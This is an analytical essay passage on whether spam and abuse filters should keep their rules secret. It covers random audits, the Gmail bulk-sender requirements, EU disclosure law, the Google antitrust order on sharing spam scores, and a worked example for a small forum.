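Twitter published much of the code of its recommendation algorithm in March 2023, but left out the parts that dealt with abuse. Readers could see the steps the algorithm followed, but they couldn't reproduce anyone's feed because Twitter didn't release the training data or the trained models.

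### Delay, chance and checks in reserve

A defender can publish old rules after replacing them. At most, the defender loses what the old rule would still have caught, plus whatever attackers can learn from it about the new one. Suppose a rule caught 1,000 messages a week when it was new but would catch only 300 a year later, because spam changes even while the rule is secret. Waiting a year to publish it avoids most of the possible damage.

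Researchers gain the most from delayed publication. Guerra and colleagues, for example, could compare six SpamAssassin releases only because they had access to all of them. Honest users gain less, and may lose if they follow a rule that no longer applies, as the applicants did in Shao and colleagues' model. Someone whose post the filter rejects today can't base an appeal on a rule that won't be published until next year, though the defender could show the current rule to an independent reviewer in confidence.

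A defender can randomize either the verdict or who gets checked. Random verdicts treat identical submissions differently, which is hard to defend in an appeal. Random checks avoid this problem because everyone who is checked faces the same standard. The IRS, the American tax authority, keeps secret the formula it uses to pick out suspicious returns, and it also audits a random sample of other returns.

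How many random checks a defender needs depends on what a caught adversary loses. Suppose a spammer earns 5 cents from every post that stays up, and replacing a banned account costs $2. If moderators check a share $p$ of all posts and recognise spam when they see it, spamming stops paying when

$$2p>0.05(1-p),$$

which means checking about 2.4% of posts. If a new account costs only 10 cents, the moderators have to check a third of them. Honest users may wait a little longer for their posts to appear. Outsiders can test the system if the defender publishes how it draws the sample and what it finds.

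Some defenders hold checks in reserve, or hide when a check has caught someone. Valve, which runs the games platform Steam, delays the bans that its anti-cheat software triggers so that people who write cheating programs can't easily tell what gave them away. Cheaters can keep playing until the ban takes effect. In July 2010 the software wrongly banned about 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. Valve found the mistake, lifted the bans and gave the players a free game. The players could protest, but they had little to argue with because they didn't know what the software had detected. Outside testers have the same difficulty with any reserve check, so a defender who uses one should probably have someone independent review its false positives.

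### A published rule for bulk mail

A defender can publish features that are hard to fake, such as the requirements for bulk senders that Gmail and Yahoo announced in October 2023. Google applies them to anyone who has sent about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts in one day. Yahoo has declined to say how many messages count as bulk.

Most of the requirements took effect in February 2024. A bulk sender has to do three main things:

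- Authenticate its mail. A system called SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC tells the receiving server what to do if neither matches the domain in the "From" line.
- Let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and stop mailing them within two days.
- Keep spam complaints below 0.3% of the mail that reaches inboxes. Google recommends staying below 0.1%.

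The 0.3% limit allows fewer than 15 complaints per 5,000 delivered messages. Google shows senders their complaint rates, updated daily, in a free service called Postmaster Tools. Senders who optimise against this number mostly do what Google wants, because they can usually reduce complaints only by sending less unwanted mail. A similar display for a filter that scores words would greatly help spammers.

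A sender can still game the complaint rate by sending extra mail that nobody complains about. If a spammer gets 10,000 messages into inboxes and 200 recipients complain, the rate is 2%. To bring it below 0.3%, the spammer would need about 57,000 more delivered messages with no complaints. Sending them to accounts they control would work only if Google took those accounts for active users. Mail that goes straight to the spam folder also attracts few complaints, so a low rate doesn't prove that recipients want the mail.

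Spammers can authenticate their mail too. In 2004 the mail-security company CipherTrust found that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks, because spammers had been quick to adopt SPF. Authentication still stops spammers from using somebody else's domain and ties complaints to their own, so they have to keep buying domains and building up a reputation for each.

Google reported that after the change, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed its recommended practices. These figures show that senders complied, but they don't measure how much less spam people received. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some non-compliant mail outright. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for large senders to Outlook.com in May 2025.

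The rules are a burden for a small charity with a long mailing list and nobody who knows how to set up DKIM. They also cause trouble for discussion lists, because adding a footer to a member's message can break its signature. In return, anyone can check a domain's authentication records in seconds. A bulk sender qualifies for help from Google once its complaint rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row, which is just as easy to check.

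### Is gaming a good reason for secrecy?

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight the risk of gaming deserves. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky criticise discussions of automated decisions for assuming that people don't respond to the system. People avoid it, change their behaviour or its inputs, or confuse it with misleading data, and the operator then corrects the rule. The law can make gaming easier by requiring disclosure, or stop the operator from responding by making rules hard to change. Bambauer and Zarsky want lawmakers to weigh secrecy's benefits to accuracy against the costs to fairness and personal autonomy, but they don't conclude that secrecy is always better.

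In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg dispute the broader belief that openness invites gaming. They argue that even people who know exactly how a system works can game it only in a narrow set of circumstances. People must be able to change the disclosed features, the change must be worth making, and it must not also produce the quality the decision-maker wants. They add that decision-makers tend to ask for more secrecy than society needs, because secrecy benefits them in other ways and other people bear much of the harm.

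A filter that relies on good words meets every condition for gaming. Adding "meeting" to a mortgage advertisement takes no effort and doesn't make anyone want the mortgage. The complaint limit for bulk mail meets none of the conditions. Mason's MIME boundary rule is harder to classify, because whoever wrote the spamware could easily fake the feature, but the customers who used it practically couldn't.

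Some features of a detector are safer to publish than others. Telling borrowers that payment history affects their credit score did little harm, because a borrower who starts paying on time becomes a better risk. But publishing the value of an old account helped create a market. American card-holders can add other people to their accounts as authorised users, and by 2007 companies were selling places on strangers' old, well-managed accounts to people who wanted a longer credit history. FICO said it would stop counting authorised-user accounts, but backed down in 2008 because that would have hurt spouses who really shared a card. Instead, it tried to filter out the purchased ones.

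The market in old accounts also shows that it isn't enough to ask what an ordinary person can change, because people can also buy what they need. A borrower can't age an account, but a company can sell the use of an old one, just as Cutwail's operators sold their customers a way past SpamAssassin. Attackers can learn much about secret rules by probing, so secrecy prevents only the additional gaming that publication would allow. Defenders who want secrecy often credit it with preventing all the gaming that full knowledge would allow.

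Both pairs of scholars accept that some features are easy to game. In practice, they mostly disagree about who should have to prove that a particular feature is. Cofone and Strandburg have the stronger argument for making the defender prove it, since only the defender can name the feature, the easiest way to change it and the people likely to do so. A defender who can't name them has no good reason to withhold the feature. But the argument applies to each feature separately, so a defender who can't justify hiding the whole rule may still be right to hide part of it.

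### What European law requires

Under EU law, some defenders can't keep their rules entirely secret. Since July 2020 the platform-to-business regulation has required marketplaces, app stores and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine their rankings, and why those parameters matter more than others. Marketplaces put this in their terms and conditions. Search engines have to publish a plain description and keep it up to date. If businesses can pay for a better position, the company also has to explain how payment affects the ranking.

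Under Article 5(6) of the regulation, companies never have to disclose their algorithms. They may also withhold other information if disclosing it would, "with reasonable certainty", enable someone to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. A possibility of gaming isn't enough, and neither, on a plain reading, is harm to the search engine alone. A search engine would therefore have to disclose that it uses links if they are a main parameter, but it could presumably keep a list of trusted sites like TrustRank's private. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground.

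The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems (the programs that choose what to show each user) and any options users have for changing them. The requirement has no exception for information that could help someone manipulate the system, but a summary of the main parameters is much less useful to a spammer than their weights would be.

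The act also generally requires a service that hosts users' content to give reasons when it removes or demotes a post, and to say whether it used automated means. It doesn't have to give reasons for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms needn't explain their spam filters to spammers. But the platform decides which posts belong in that category, so an honest shopkeeper whom the filter mistakes for a spammer may get no explanation either.

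EU law also requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to disclose some information to selected outsiders. Regulators can make these companies explain how their algorithms work and how they test them, and independent auditors examine the companies every year. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study certain risks. A company can ask for a data request to be changed if fulfilling it would create serious security weaknesses. This access lets outsiders test the systems without revealing their rules to every spammer, but it doesn't directly help a person appealing a decision.

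### Google's spam scores in court

An American court has ordered Google to share some of its spam detector's results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), he ordered Google to give qualified competitors a spam score for every page in its index, along with the page's address, when Google first saw it and last visited it, and a marker for the type of device.

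The order doesn't require Google to hand over the program that produces the scores. A separate provision on user data expressly exempts algorithms and ranking signals. According to the marketing agency Momentic's notes on the September 2025 opinion, the judge also refused to make Google share its measures of page quality and popularity, because they came largely from Google's own engineering.

Google argued at the 2025 hearing on remedies, and again in January 2026, that sharing the scores with competitors would help spammers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit in which Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity." She warned that spammers could get the scores if a competitor leaked them or was hacked, which she called "a realistic outcome" because the data are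 so valuable. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites and fill them with spam, and they could use the scores to look for sites to attack that Google considers safe.

Reid's example is plausible, and a leak could also help spammers train an imitation of Google's detector, which they could then use to test pages in private. Researchers did this with Proofpoint's leaked scores, and Google's scores for a vast number of pages would be ideal training material. But Reid's claim that outside knowledge of a spam-fighting signal "eliminates" its value goes too far, since SpamAssassin's public rules kept catching spam for years. Spammers would also learn less from the scores of high-ranking sites than from those of obscure ones, because they can already see which sites rank well.

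The digital-rights group Public Knowledge (2026) told the court that the judgment had enough safeguards even if Google's index data were a trade secret, and that courts routinely order monopolists to share proprietary information. A competitor that receives the data must promise not to sell it or pass it on. It must also meet security standards and agree to regular audits, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). At Google's request, Judge Mehta added a yearly check that each company still qualifies, reasoning that an audit might come only after somebody had misused the data.

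These measures should deter deliberate misuse, but someone could still break into a competitor's computers. The damage from a leak would depend partly on the age of the data. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* describes the order as covering a one-time snapshot. Old scores would gradually become less useful to spammers, although a respectable university website is likely to stay respectable for years. But old data also help competitors less. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that Google should have to supply fresh data, and points out that even then competitors would receive only a small part of what a search engine needs.

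Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. He refused on 7 May. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he found that sharing was still months away, so it posed no immediate harm, and wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might cause. He did not decide the argument about spam. The government has to give 45 days' notice before any sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

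In its brief later that month, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling and to keep search data from AI companies such as OpenAI (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The remedies had formally taken effect on 3 February, but the two sides still had no licence terms or privacy safeguards. By the end of October, Mehta was worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). In November, the appeals court scheduled oral arguments for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

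### A decision for a small forum

Small defenders face the same choice with less at stake and without lawyers. Suppose three volunteers run a gardening forum (the numbers are invented). New members write 1,000 posts a month, of which 300 are spam. The software blocks any post that matches one of 40 patterns on a public list and shows the writer which pattern it matched. It catches 180 of the spam posts and wrongly blocks 21 of the 700 legitimate ones. One volunteer suggests hiding the list.

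The volunteers look at the 120 spam posts that got through. Ninety show no sign that anybody had read the list, and seem to come from programs that paste the same text into thousands of forums. The other 30 contain text that narrowly avoids a match, such as a banned phrase with one letter changed. Hiding the list and the error messages might stop up to 30 more posts a month. Spammers would work out some of the patterns by trial and error, so the volunteers assume it would stop 20.

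Of the 21 honest writers, 15 currently read the error message, rephrase their post and get it through. Without the message, they would have to ask for help.

| Effect of hiding the list | Posts a month | Minutes for each | Volunteers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam they no longer delete by hand | 20 | 0.5 | 10 minutes saved |
| Honest writers who ask what went wrong | 15 | 3 | 45 minutes spent |

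Secrecy would add 35 minutes a month to the volunteers' work, and some of the 15 writers would probably leave the forum instead of asking. The result would be different if spam did more damage. On a forum where people buy and sell, 20 more fraudulent offers could easily do more harm than annoying 15 members.

The volunteers then review each pattern. Twenty-eight express a policy, such as no loan offers and no phone numbers in titles. Members can follow these rules, so they stay public. The other 12 match particular spam campaigns, for example by the address of one online shop. No honest member has ever triggered them, and any spammer can get around them by registering another address. The existing 12 are already known, so hiding them would achieve little. But the volunteers decide to keep new patterns of this kind private and publish each one three months after its last match.

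The forum discloses in its public rules that it also uses private checks. When a private check blocks a post, the poster gets a message that gives this as the reason and includes an address for appeals. A spammer learns a little from the message, but would have learned almost as much from seeing that the post never appeared. The volunteers delete any private pattern once they find that it has blocked two honest posts.

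They also publish a rule that is harder to evade. A volunteer must approve links from a new account until the member has had five posts accepted on five different days. A spammer can meet this condition, but it takes at least five days for each account. A newcomer sharing a link to a seed catalogue may have to wait until the evening for approval.

Much forum spam aims to get a page into search results, so the volunteers reduce that reward too. Search Engine Journal's *Spam Guide Update, Restaurant Controls & AI Mode Revenue* reports that in October 2026 Google advised platforms to keep pages made only for direct sharing out of its index. The volunteers add a "noindex" tag to the forum's pages of this kind, which hold members' planting plans, and leave ordinary discussions searchable. They don't block Google's crawler from the tagged pages, because the tag works only if the crawler can read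 it.

To find out what the filter misses, the defenders read 100 randomly chosen accepted posts each month. If three are spam, the true share of spam among accepted posts is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. That range is too wide to compare one month with the next, but the sample would reveal a serious failure.

If the forum serves people in the EU and carries advertising, it probably comes under the Digital Services Act. Its terms must then describe the automatic filter, and it must give reasons for removing honest members' posts, which the error messages already do with a little more detail. The act exempts small businesses from having to explain recommender systems.

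The volunteers don't yet know whether secrecy keeps campaign patterns working longer. To find out, they can toss a coin for each of the next 20 patterns, publishing it at once on heads and keeping it private on tails. They show the same error message either way, so that only publication differs. If the published patterns stop matching spam within a week or two and the private ones last for months, the volunteers should keep such patterns private. If both kinds last about equally long, they can publish them all and avoid the appeals.
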